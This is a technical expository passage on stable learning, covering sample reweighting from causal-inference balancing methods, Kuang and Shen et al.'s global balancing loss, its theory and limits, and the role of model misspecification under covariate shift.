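# Stable learning by sample reweighting, and the limits of confounder balancing in deep networks

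## Spurious correlations and weighting in causal inference before 2018

Stable learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a predictor that stays accurate when new data differ from the training data. Each method gives every training sample a weight, a non-negative number that multiplies that sample's loss. It chooses the weights to make the input features statistically independent, then trains the predictor on the weighted data. The technique comes from causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates the effect of a drug or policy that was not assigned at random. Statisticians had already worked out how to use weights to make unlike groups comparable, and around 2018 machine-learning researchers applied the idea to prediction.

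In *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, to recognise dogs from photographs, most of which showed the dog in water. They then drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that count most towards the prediction, and found that both the dog and the water were highlighted. They explain that dog features and water features are correlated in the training photos. Because dog features are also correlated with the label "dog", water features become correlated with the label too. A network that relies on both will tend to misclassify a dog without water or a cat with water.

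Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, supply the vocabulary for this case. An environment is one joint distribution of features and outcome, such as one hospital's patients or one kind of photo background. The features $X$ split into stable variables $S$ and unstable variables $V$ (Kuang and colleagues call the latter "noisy features"), and for every environment $e$

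$$\Pr(Y^e=y \mid S^e=s, V^e=v) = \Pr(Y^e=y \mid S^e=s) = P(y \mid s).$$

In words, $S$ has the same relation to the outcome in every environment, and $V$ adds nothing to the prediction once $S$ is known. The dog's ears and muzzle belong to $S$, and the water belongs to $V$. Kuang and colleagues call the stable variables causal, though they concede that "structural" may fit better in some applications, since whiskers, for example, do not strictly cause a photo to show a cat. The definition allows $S$ and $V$ to be independent, or either to influence the other. It can fail when an unrecorded factor affects the outcome and is correlated with $V$, because $V$ then carries information about the outcome in one environment and perhaps none in the next.

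A spurious correlation is an association between an unstable variable and the outcome that can change or vanish in another environment. Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the outcome given the features stays fixed. If the equation above holds, environments can differ only by covariate shift.

Suppose the training set has 450 images of dogs in water, 50 of dogs on land, 50 of cats in water and 450 of cats on land. A classifier that labels every image with water "dog" and every other image "cat" is right 90% of the time on this set, but only 10% of the time in an environment where the proportions are reversed.

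### Importance weighting

The classical remedy for covariate shift is to weight the training data until they resemble the test data. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}.$$

The reason it works is one line of algebra. Write $\ell(x,y)$ for the loss on a sample. Since $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in training and test,

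$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(x,y)] = \iint \ell(x,y)\,p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,p_{\text{train}}(x)\,dy\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell(x,y)].$$

The weighted average loss on the training data estimates the loss on the test data, provided that every kind of input in the test data also occurs in training.

Shimodaira proved that in large samples this ratio is the best weight when the model is misspecified, meaning that the model class cannot express the true relation between features and outcome. When the model class can express it, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best choice lies somewhere between the two. Given enough data, a correctly specified model would learn without weights that the animal's shape decides the label and the water adds nothing, so weighting is useful when the model is misspecified or data are scarce.

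Computing the ratio requires knowing the test distribution. If the test set contains the four kinds of photo in equal numbers, the common kinds (dogs in water, cats on land) get a weight of 250/450, or about 0.56, and the rare kinds get 250/50, or 5. If the test set has the reversed proportions, the weights are 1/9 and 9, and a model trained with them will learn to associate land with dogs. Weights for one environment can therefore be harmful in another. Kuang and colleagues make this objection to importance weighting. They make a related objection to methods that keep the relations that are invariant across several training datasets, which is that these methods cannot address a shift that none of the datasets contains.

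The weights for equal numbers have the advantage of making water and animal independent, so water alone doesn't help predict the animal. Finding such weights doesn't seem to require a forecast of the test environment, only a way to remove the dependence already present in the training data, and causal inference had one.

### Confounding and the propensity score

Suppose someone wants to know whether a flu vaccine keeps people out of hospital. The vaccine is the treatment $T$ (1 or 0), hospitalisation is the outcome $Y$, and age is a confounder $X$: older people are more likely to take the vaccine, and more likely to end up in hospital anyway. With invented figures for 1,000 people:

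| | Vaccinated | Hospitalised | Unvaccinated | Hospitalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Young | 100 | 1 (1%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 41 (8.2%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

The vaccine halves the risk at every age, but it looks dangerous in the bottom row because most of the vaccinated people are old. Vaccination is correlated with age here, roughly as water is correlated with the dog's shape in the photographs, and the naive comparison goes wrong for the same reason the classifier does.

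Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, set out the standard framework. Each person has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it, and the data only ever reveal one of them. The target is the average treatment effect, $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$. The propensity score is the probability of treatment given the covariates (the recorded background features),

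$$e(x) = \Pr(T=1 \mid X=x),$$

and their central theorem is that among people with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in the treated and the untreated group. A single number therefore does the work of the whole list of covariates. To recover the treatment effect they need two further conditions. Given $X$, treatment must be independent of the potential outcomes, which statisticians call unconfoundedness or ignorability, and $0 < e(x) < 1$ must hold for every $x$.

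Inverse propensity weighting turns the score into sample weights: $1/e(X_i)$ for a treated person, $1/(1-e(X_i))$ for an untreated one. Under the two conditions,

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{T\,Y}{e(X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{e(X)\,\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X]}{e(X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)],$$

and likewise for $Y(0)$. In the example, old people have a score of 0.8 and young people 0.2. The 100 unvaccinated old people get weight 5 and the 400 unvaccinated young people 1.25, so that each set counts as 500, and the vaccinated group works out the same way in mirror image. The weighted hospitalisation rates are 5.5% with the vaccine and 11% without, which is the correct halving.

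Kuang and colleagues credit the weighting to Rosenbaum and Rubin, but the three applications in their 1983 paper are matching, subclassification and covariance adjustment. Hainmueller's *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (2012) attributes the weighting estimator to work by Hirano, Imbens and Ridder in the early 2000s, and likens it to a survey-sampling correction that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952.

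### Overlap and effective sample size

The condition $0 < e(x) < 1$ is called overlap. The analogous requirement for prediction is that every combination of feature values has positive probability in training. For example, if the training set has no dogs on land, no weights can make animal and background independent while keeping both animals and both backgrounds in the data.

Overlap gets harder to satisfy as the number of covariates grows. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that analysts add covariates to make unconfoundedness more believable, but each addition also makes the treatment easier to predict and so pushes $e(x)$ towards 0 or 1. They study strict overlap, which requires $\eta \le e(x) \le 1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$, and prove that it limits the average difference in covariate means between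 treated and untreated groups. The limit tightens as covariates are added, so with very many covariates the two groups must already be nearly alike on average, as the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. This is a problem for weighting data with hundreds of features, because the groups that most need weighting are the ones that fail the condition.

Even when overlap holds, weighting costs precision. If outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights are unrelated to them, the weighted mean has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted mean of $m$ samples has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size,

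$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

a formula that *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits to Kish in 1965. The paper that introduces *balance* (2023), a software package for correcting biased samples, stresses the assumption behind it, that weights and outcome do not correlate. In the vaccine example they do (both depend on age), so the formula is only a guide there.

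For the 500 unvaccinated people, the effective sample size is $1000^2/(100 \times 25 + 400 \times 1.5625) = 320$. If age decided vaccination almost completely, with 5 old people and 495 young people unvaccinated, each of the old people would get weight 100 and the effective sample size would fall to about 20. Collecting more data of the same kind raises the effective sample size but not its ratio to the actual sample size. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) proves, for one class of survey weights, that this ratio, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$, converges to $(\mathbb{E}w)^2/\mathbb{E}(w^2)$. The effective sample size shrinks as the correlation that the weights have to remove gets stronger, and stable learning has the same problem.

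### Balancing the features directly

In practice the propensity score is unknown, and analysts usually estimate it with a logistic regression. A wrong model gives weights that fail to balance the covariates, and Hainmueller describes researchers alternating by hand between refitting the score and checking the balance. Estimation error also distorts the weights most where overlap is weakest. Athey, Imbens and Wager (2016), in *Approximate Residual Balancing*, note that when $e(x)$ is close to 1, dividing by $1-\hat e(x)$ greatly magnifies small inaccuracies.

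The alternative is to skip the score and search for weights that produce balance. For a single treatment, and balancing only the first moments (the means), the formula that Kuang and colleagues give amounts to

$$\min_{w \ge 0} \left\| \mu_1(w) - \mu_0(w) \right\|_2^2, \qquad \mu_t(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[T_i=t]\,X_i}{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[T_i=t]}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[T_i=t]$ is 1 for people in group $t$ and 0 for everyone else, so $\mu_1(w)$ and $\mu_0(w)$ are the weighted averages of the covariates among the treated and the untreated. The norm is taken over the difference between these averages. When the weights make this difference zero, the two groups have the same weighted mean for every covariate. This is the simplest example of a balancing loss, a number that measures the dependence remaining after weighting.

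The mean determines the whole distribution of a covariate with two values, such as old and young, but two groups can share a mean age in years while one has far more infants and pensioners. Matching the means is still enough if the outcome is linear in the covariates. Athey and colleagues show that the bias of a weighted average then depends only on the gap in means, so matching the means is more important than getting the propensity model exactly right. If the outcome is nonlinear, the analyst also has to balance higher moments and interactions.

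Usually many sets of weights satisfy the balance conditions, and the methods differ in which set they pick. Hainmueller considers the effect on people who took the treatment, so the treated keep equal weights and only the controls get new ones. Entropy balancing minimises

$$\sum_{i:T_i=0} w_i \log(w_i/q_i),$$

where the $q_i$ are starting weights, normally uniform, subject to the $w_i$ being non-negative, summing to one, and reproducing exactly the treated group's value of each chosen moment (a mean, a variance, an interaction). The problem is convex, and each solution weight is proportional to $q_i \exp(-\sum_r \lambda_r c_r(X_i))$, with one multiplier $\lambda_r$ for each balanced moment $c_r$. A computer can therefore search over a handful of multipliers instead of thousands of weights. Poor overlap is still fatal. Hainmueller imagines a treated group with 1% men and a control group with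 99%: with limited data there may be no positive weights that satisfy the constraints, or a few controls may carry nearly all of the weight.

Zubizarreta (2015), in *Stable Weights that Balance Covariates for Estimation With Incomplete Outcome Data*, relaxes exact balance to a tolerance that the researcher sets in advance, and chooses the minimum-variance weights that meet it. For weights that sum to one, this is equivalent to maximising the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = 1/\sum w_i^2$. Tightening the tolerance can only increase the variance of the weights, and the size of the increase can be calculated from the optimisation problem.

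With more covariates than control samples, exact balance is generally impossible and even a small tolerance may be out of reach. Athey and colleagues respond by combining weights with a regression. They fit a lasso (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients) to the controls, giving coefficients $\hat\beta$. Next they find weights $\gamma_i$ that trade off $\sum \gamma_i^2$ against the largest remaining gap in any covariate's mean. Finally they apply those weights to the regression's residuals, the part of the outcome that the lasso missed. The error in the estimated untreated outcome is at most

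$$\left\| \bar X_t - \sum_i \gamma_i X_i \right\|_\infty \left\| \hat\beta - \beta \right\|_1 + \left| \sum_i \gamma_i \varepsilon_i \right|,$$

where $\bar X_t$ is the treated group's mean, $\beta$ the true coefficients, $\varepsilon_i$ the noise, and the sums run over the controls. The bias term is a product, so neither factor has to vanish. Imperfect balance is tolerable if the regression is roughly right, and the reverse. The price is a heavy reliance on linearity, which both the regression and the balancing step assume.

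### What prediction lacks

All of these methods require the analyst to choose a treatment, such as the vaccine, and to have measured what they believe is a complete list of confounders, the variables that affect both treatment and outcome. Kuang and colleagues identify both requirements as the obstacle to using balancing for prediction, where many features may matter and nobody knows beforehand which ones do. The dog photographs, for example, come with only pixels and labels. Nobody has singled out water as the variable to study or listed the features to balance against it, and an analyst who could do so could have designed the classifier to ignore water. The 2018 proposal was to use each feature in turn as the treatment, with all the others as its confounders.

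## Making every feature a treatment in turn, 2018

The idea first appeared in work on image classification. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017) built it into a classifier, causally regularised logistic regression, in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (first circulated as *On image classification: Correlation v.s. causality*). Kuang and colleagues, a team that shares three authors with the first, then developed Deep Global Balancing Regression, which adds a neural network to compress the features, and supplied the theory.

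Both teams look for a single set of $n$ weights, one per sample, that balances the data whichever of the $p$ features is the treatment. Running an ordinary balancing method once per feature would take $p \times n$ weights, which Shen and colleagues rule out as infeasible for large $p$. It would also produce $p$ differently weighted datasets, when the classifier needs one.

### The global balancing loss

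All features are 0 or 1 in both papers. Let $X_j$ be the column of values of feature $j$, $X_{-j}$ the table of all the other features, $W$ the column of sample weights, and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry. The loss is

$$B(W) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \left\| \frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W \odot X_j)}{W^{T}X_j} - \frac{X_{-j}^{T}(W \odot (1-X_j))}{W^{T}(1-X_j)} \right\|_2^2 .$$

Each term of the sum is the balancing loss for a single treatment, feature $j$. Suppose $j$ is "water". The product $W \odot X_j$ keeps the weights of the photos with water and sets the rest to zero, so the first fraction gives the weighted averages of the other features over those photos, such as the share that show a muzzle or the share that show grass. The second fraction gives the same averages for photos without water. The outer sum repeats the comparison for every feature.

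For 0/1 features, the gap in feature $k$ between the two groups equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_W(X_j, X_k)}{\tilde p_j(1-\tilde p_j)},$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_W$ is the weighted covariance and $\tilde p_j$ the weighted share of samples with $X_j=1$. The loss is therefore zero exactly when every pair of features has zero weighted covariance. Two binary features with zero covariance are independent, so a loss of zero means pairwise independence: every two features are independent of each other.

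### A two-variable example

Suppose there is one stable variable $S$ and one unstable variable $V$, each equal to 1 half the time, and they agree in 90% of the training data. The outcome $Y$ depends only on $S$.

| $S$ | $V$ | Share of data | $P(Y=1)$ | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 0.8 | 0.556 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.8 | 5 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.2 | 5 | 25% |
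| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.2 | 0.556 | 25% |

Without weights, $V$ averages 0.9 when $S=1$ and 0.1 when $S=0$. The gap is 0.8, and its square is 0.64. Making $V$ the treatment adds another 0.64, so the loss is 1.28. The weights in the table make all four cells count equally, so both gaps are 0 and the loss is 0.

In the raw data, 90% of the samples with $V=1$ also have $S=1$, so their average outcome is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. The average for $V=0$ is 0.26. Someone who looked only at $V$ would see a gap of 0.48 and conclude that $V$ is a useful predictor. After weighting, each $V$ group is half $S=1$ and half $S=0$, so both averages are 0.5 and the gap is 0. The gap for $S$ is 0.6 before and after weighting, because the weights don't change the distribution of $Y$ within each value of $S$.

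The weights reduce precision, as they do in causal inference. The ratio of effective to actual sample size is $1/(0.9 \times 0.556^2 + 0.1 \times 5^2) = 0.36$, so 1,000 weighted samples give about as much precision as 360 unweighted ones. Given enough data, a logistic regression on $S$ and $V$ together wouldn't need the weights, because here it is correctly specified.

Kuang and colleagues acknowledge this point for small problems, writing that ordinary least squares is enough when there are a few discrete features and plenty of data. They are concerned with problems where many features matter relative to the number of samples. There the lasso drops some features that affect the outcome, and the coefficients of the features it keeps absorb part of the missing effects. How much they absorb depends on the covariance between the kept and dropped features, so the predictions become inaccurate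 if that covariance changes in a new environment.

### Fitting the weights and the classifier together

Both papers choose the weights $W$ and the regression coefficients $\beta$ in one optimisation:

$$\min_{W,\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i \log\bigl(1+\exp((1-2Y_i)\,X_i\beta)\bigr)$$

subject to

$$B(W) \le \gamma_1,\quad W \ge 0,\quad \|W\|_2^2 \le \gamma_2,\quad \|\beta\|_2^2 \le \gamma_3,\quad \|\beta\|_1 \le \gamma_4,\quad \Bigl(\sum_i W_i - 1\Bigr)^2 \le \gamma_5 .$$

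The objective is the usual logistic loss with a weight on each sample. The factor $1-2Y_i$ only flips the sign according to the label. The first constraint limits the imbalance. The limit on $\|W\|_2^2$ keeps a few samples from carrying all the weight. If the weights sum to one, it keeps the effective sample size at $1/\gamma_2$ or more. The two constraints on $\beta$ are the standard elastic net, which discourages large coefficients and sets some to zero. The last constraint rules out the solution in which every weight is zero.

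In practice the constraints become penalties, each with its own multiplier $\lambda$. The algorithm alternates between updating $\beta$ with $W$ fixed, which is an ordinary weighted regression, and taking a gradient step on $W$ with $\beta$ fixed. Writing each weight as a square, $W_i = \omega_i^2$, keeps it non-negative. Each round takes on the order of $np^2$ operations. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019), which adapts the method to convolutional networks, identifies two obstacles to doing so: the loss requires binary features, and every round requires new weights for the whole training set.

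In joint fitting, the prediction loss can work against balancing. Its derivative with respect to $W_i$ is sample $i$'s own loss, so this part of the gradient step takes the most weight away from the samples that the classifier currently gets wrong. For a classifier that relies on water, those are the dogs on land and the cats in water, to which balancing has to give more weight. The multiplier on the balancing loss determines which effect is stronger.

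Shen and colleagues defend joint fitting by comparing it with a two-step method that first selects causal features by balancing and then runs a logistic regression on them. That method's results depend on the selection threshold, and it did worse than the joint method in their experiments. This counts against hard selection, but the comparison doesn't test the other obvious alternative of fitting the weights without the labels and then training the classifier on the weighted data.

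### What the autoencoder is for

Twenty binary features have $2^{20}$, or about a million, possible combinations of values, and a training set of a few thousand samples contains very few of them. Kuang and colleagues therefore compress the features with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The encoder uses several sigmoid layers to turn a sample $X_i$ into a short vector $\phi(X_i)$, and the decoder uses that vector to produce $\hat X_i$, a reconstruction of the sample.

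The objective changes in three places. The classifier predicts from $\phi(X_i)\beta$ instead of $X_i\beta$. The penalties now include a weighted reconstruction error, so that the short encoded vector keeps most of the information in the input. In the balancing loss, the treatment is still a raw feature $X_j$, but the loss now balances the encoded values $\phi(X_{-j})$, computed by setting feature $j$ to zero and encoding the result. The algorithm updates $W$, $\beta$ and the network's parameters in turn. Each round takes on the order of $npd$ operations, where $d$ is the number of units in the widest hidden layer.

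They give two reasons for expecting the encoder to help. A nonlinear encoder can represent interactions between features, which a logistic regression on the raw features cannot. Balance should also be easier to achieve in fewer dimensions, with less extreme weights. For the second reason they cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which some map into roughly $\log n$ dimensions nearly preserves the distances between $n$ points. The argument is loose, because the lemma guarantees that such a map exists, not that a trained autoencoder is one, and balancing does not depend on distances between points. If the encoder discards part of the input, the averages of $\phi(X_{-j})$ can also be equal while the features themselves remain imbalanced.

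### What the theory proves

The theory rests on two assumptions. One is stability: $P(y \mid s)$ is the same in every environment and $V$ adds nothing to it. The other is overlap, now required of every feature in turn:

$$0 < P(X_j = 1 \mid X_{-j}) < 1 \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Overlap for every feature means that all $2^p$ combinations of values have positive probability. Under overlap, flipping any one feature in a combination with positive probability gives another with positive probability, and repeated flips reach every combination.

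The main theorem is that under overlap, with $p$ fixed, the weights

$$W_i = \frac{1}{P(X_i)}$$

bring the balancing loss to zero as $n$ goes to infinity. The proof is short. A combination $x$ makes up a share $P(x)$ of the data, and each of its samples has weight $1/P(x)$, so every combination ends up with the same total weight. Among the combinations with $X_j=1$, exactly half have $X_k=1$, and the same is true among those with $X_j=0$. Every gap is therefore $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$. In the two-variable example the formula gives weights of $1/0.45=2.22$ and $1/0.05=20$, which are the weights in the table multiplied by four.

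These weights produce more than pairwise independence. Each combination has weighted probability $1/2^p$, which is the product of $p$ marginal probabilities of one half, so the features are mutually independent. This stronger property is what separates $V$ from the outcome. In the weighted data,

$$P(Y=y \mid V=v) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y \mid S) \mid V=v\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y \mid S)\bigr] = P(Y=y).$$

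The first step uses stability, and the second uses the independence of $V$ from all the stable variables jointly. Kuang and colleagues conclude that checking which features still correlate with $Y$ after weighting identifies the stable variables. That check never selects an unstable variable, but it can miss stable ones. For example, if $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent, evenly split binary features and $Y$ is 1 exactly when they differ, neither feature correlates with $Y$ on its own.

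The theorem proves that good weights exist, but not that minimising $B(W)$ finds them. $B(W)$ is zero whenever the features are pairwise independent, and many sets of weights achieve that without making the features mutually independent. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent coin flips, $Y=1$ exactly when they differ, and $V$ matches $Y$ in 90% of the training data. All eight combinations of $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ occur, and stability holds. But $V$ is independent of $S_1$ and of $S_2$ separately, so the balancing loss is already zero with equal weights, and the penalty on $\|W\|_2^2$ favours leaving them equal. A classifier trained on this data can reach 90% accuracy from $V$ alone, and its accuracy will fall sharply when $V$ stops matching $Y$.

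Kuang and colleagues note that their loss covers only first moments and that one can add interactions as extra features. Adding the product $S_1S_2$ would fix this example. But 20 features have 190 products of two features and 1,140 of three, and each one the analyst adds must also be balanced using the same limited data.

### Missing combinations

Overlap in the population doesn't guarantee that every combination turns up in a finite sample. Let $m$ be the number of combinations that are absent, and let $\alpha$ be the largest gap left in any feature's weighted mean, over all choices of treatment, when the weights are inverse frequencies. A lemma in Kuang and colleagues' extended paper gives $\alpha$ as a function of $m$ and $p$ alone. It is 0 when nothing is missing,

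$$\alpha = \frac{2^{p-2}}{2^{p-1}-m} - \frac12 \quad \text{for } 0 < m \le 2^{p-2},$$

and it rises to 1, the largest possible gap, once half the combinations are missing.

The lemma states these values as equalities, but its proof only establishes a worst case. The remaining imbalance depends on which combinations are missing as well as on how many. For example, four binary features have 16 combinations. If eight are missing because features 1 and 2 always agree, the gap between those two features is 1 and no weights can reduce it, as in the lemma. If the eight missing combinations are instead those with an odd number of ones, each feature is 1 in four of the remaining eight and each pair of features is jointly 1 in two, so equal weights balance every pair exactly and $\alpha=0$.

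The same caution applies to their formula for the expected value of $\alpha$, which falls with $n$ and rises with $p$. The formula averages the worst-case values and treats every way of dividing $n$ samples among the combinations as equally likely, which isn't how random sampling works. Their synthetic experiments use at least 20 features and at most 4,000 samples, so more than 99% of the combinations are absent and the lemma's value is 1 throughout. They concede that overlap is a strong assumption and that exact balancing weights are unavailable when $p$ is large, and claim only that the weights still reduce the covariance among features.

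### The risk bound

Their last theoretical result allows for imperfect balance. Freeze the weights after some rounds of training. Let $\tilde p_x$ be the weighted frequency of combination $x$, and $p_x$ the frequency it would have if the features were independent with the same weighted marginals. The imbalance at $x$ is $\epsilon_x = \tilde p_x - p_x$. Write $L_P(f)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ in the population with independent features, $\hat f$ for the predictor that training finds, and $f^*$ for the best one in the model class. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

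$$L_P(\hat f) \le L_P(f^*) + R_n + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} + 2\,\max_{x,f}\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y) \mid x]\,\sum_x |\epsilon_x| .$$

The term $R_n$ measures the network's complexity and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and the next term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. Both would appear in a standard bound for unweighted training. The last term, which is added to these, is the worst expected loss times the total imbalance. More data shrink it only if they also improve the balance.

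In the two-variable example, $\sum_x|\epsilon_x|$ is 0.8 without weights, because each of the four cells is 0.2 away from 0.25. With weights, it is 0. The sum measures departure from mutual independence, but the algorithm minimises a balancing loss that measures pairwise dependence. For the eight even-parity points, the balancing loss is 0 and $\sum_x|\epsilon_x|$ is 1. With 20 evenly split features and 4,000 samples, nearly all of the independent distribution falls on combinations missing from the sample, so the sum is close to its maximum of 2 whatever the weights.

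The bound also covers only one target, the population with independent features. Kuang and colleagues correctly conclude from it that simpler models and better balance both lower the bound. A guarantee for an arbitrary new environment would need a further argument connecting this population to that environment.

### The experiments

Shen and colleagues tested their classifier on ten categories of photos from YFCC100M, a large collection of tagged images. They sorted each category into five contexts, which for dogs were grass, beach, car, sea and snow. They trained on three contexts in proportions of 66%, 17% and 17%, validated on the fourth and tested on the fifth. The features were "visual words", which record the presence of small image patterns.

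On dogs, their method classified 72.7% of the test images correctly, against 58.6% for the best rival (a support vector machine) and 56.5% for plain logistic regression. It had the highest accuracy in nine of the ten categories, but its other leads were much smaller. The next largest was about five points, for cats, and on trees it led by 0.6 points. On bridges, plain logistic regression was more accurate, at 64.4% to 61.7%. Shen and colleagues measured how far the average training image lay from the average test image in each category, and found that their method's advantage tended to grow with that distance. Both were largest for dogs. This trend is what one would expect if the weights work by removing context bias, but there are only ten categories, and dogs account for much of it.

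They also located each classifier's five most important features. Their method mostly picked patterns on the object, such as a dog's nose and fur, while plain logistic regression often picked the background. Their method also used some background features in the train category, which they attribute to that category's low bias.

A second test used Office-Caltech, a set of object photos from four sources. Shen and colleagues trained on one source and tested on another, for all twelve pairings. Their method averaged 89.5% accuracy, against 81.0% for plain logistic regression. But logistic regression with an $L_1$ penalty, which their method also includes, reached 88.8% without any sample weights, so the penalty alone gives most of the improvement. They didn't compare their method with convolutional networks, arguing that a few thousand images couldn't train one from scratch and that a pretrained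 network would already have seen nearly every context.

Kuang and colleagues mainly used synthetic data, with 1,000 to 4,000 samples and 20 to 80 binary features. The outcome depended on the stable variables both linearly and through products of neighbouring features, so a logistic regression on the raw features was misspecified. They created environments by biased selection, keeping a sample with probability $r$ if its unstable variables matched the outcome and with probability $1-r$ if not. They trained with $r$ of 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85 and tested at values on both sides of 0.5, where the spurious correlation changes sign.

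They scored each method by its average error across environments and by the standard deviation of that error, which they call the stability error. Logistic regression, with or without an autoencoder, did well when the test $r$ was near the training value and got much worse as the test $r$ moved away from it. Adding the balancing loss made the error vary less with the test $r$, and the full method, which combines balancing with an autoencoder, was the most accurate and the most stable. They plot these results but give no table of errors.

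Selecting on the match between $V$ and $Y$ makes $V$ informative about $Y$ even when $S$ is known, which violates the stability assumption. Kuang and colleagues did this deliberately to show that the method can help where the theory doesn't apply. Their extended paper adds a version that satisfies the assumption by varying the relation between $V$ and $S$ instead. The methods rank the same in both versions.

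The tuning procedure calls for some caution. With only one training environment, the paper builds validation environments by resampling the training data to shift the unstable variables. Because those variables are unknown, it uses the features that show little effect after balancing. If the method mistakes a stable variable for an unstable one, the validation sets carry the same mistake. The paper tunes both its own method and the baselines to minimise average error plus five times stability error. Raising the multiplier on the balancing loss at first reduced both errors, but beyond some point the stability error kept falling while the average error rose.

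Both teams also used feedback on a handbag advertisement in WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, with 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes. They trained on users in their twenties and tested on four age groups. In both papers, the balanced method had about the same error as the others on users in their twenties and the lowest error on the three older groups. Kuang and colleagues kept only features equal to one in 20% to 80% of samples to improve overlap, but this doesn't ensure that combinations of those features occur.

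On stability error, though, their method did worse than the baselines. They attribute this to differences between age groups in the share of users who liked the advertisement. After they resampled every group to the overall share of 13.8%, their method did better than the baselines on both measures. The resampling uses the test labels, which nobody has when deploying a predictor. The stability assumption also allows the share of likes to differ between environments when the stable variables differ, so the resampling removes a kind of shift the method is supposed to tolerate.

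## Why wrong models need decorrelated features, 2020

One objection to sample weights, which goes back to Shimodaira, is that a correctly specified model does best without them when there is enough data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends this objection to finite samples and to every possible algorithm.

They bound the excess risk, which is the gap in expected test loss between the fitted model and the true one. For unweighted maximum likelihood with $d$ parameters and enough samples, it is at most

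$$c\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})\,\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, where $c$ is a constant. $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the training and test distributions, which measure how precisely each kind of data determines the parameters. Ge and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can beat $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\mathcal I_S^{-1})/n$ by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it knows how the features are distributed in the test data.

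The trace determines how much more data the shift requires. In a linear regression on two standardised features whose correlation is 0.8 in training and −0.8 in the test environment, the trace is 9.1, against 2 with no shift, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 4.6 times as much data. Enough data will always achieve that accuracy, without weights or any knowledge of the test environment. Ge and colleagues add that modern models are expressive enough to be "approximately" well specified.

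*Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) and *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) start from the opposite premise, that analysts rarely have the right model. Both appeared in the 2020 proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference. The premise matters because, as Ge and colleagues later proved, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer under misspecification in cases where importance weighting converges to the right one.

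Weighting can matter even for flexible models. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, a method that covers both linear and highly flexible models. They show that the fitted function converges to the best approximation in the model class. If the class contains the true function, that function is the best approximation under any weights. Otherwise, the best approximation depends on the weights. A class of smooth functions is misspecified, for example, if the true relation has a jump. Enlarging a model brings it closer to correct specification, so the weights matter to varying degrees.

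Importance weighting targets a known test distribution. Stable learning doesn't have one, so it needs another reason to weight towards independent features. That reason comes from how a wrong model uses $V$.

### How an omitted term leaks into the coefficient of V

Suppose a patient's risk depends only on age and rises steeply after 80. A straight line in age can't fit that steep rise. Owning a walking stick adds no information about risk once age is known, but it is common among the very old, so a linear regression on both features gives it a positive coefficient. This improves predictions where stick owners are mostly very old, but not at a hospital that gives a stick to everyone with a sprained ankle.

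In general, let the true relation be

$$Y = S\beta_S + g(S) + \varepsilon,$$

where $g$ collects the nonlinear terms and interactions and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to the features. The analyst omits $g$ and fits a linear regression on $S$ and a single unstable variable $V$, with all features centred at zero. Least squares makes the residual uncorrelated with $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V\,(Y - S\hat\beta_S - V\hat\beta_V)\bigr] = 0.$$

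Substituting the true relation for $Y$ and solving for $\hat\beta_V$ gives

$$\hat\beta_V = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V g(S)] + \mathbb{E}[V S]\,(\beta_S - \hat\beta_S)}{\mathbb{E}[V^2]} .$$

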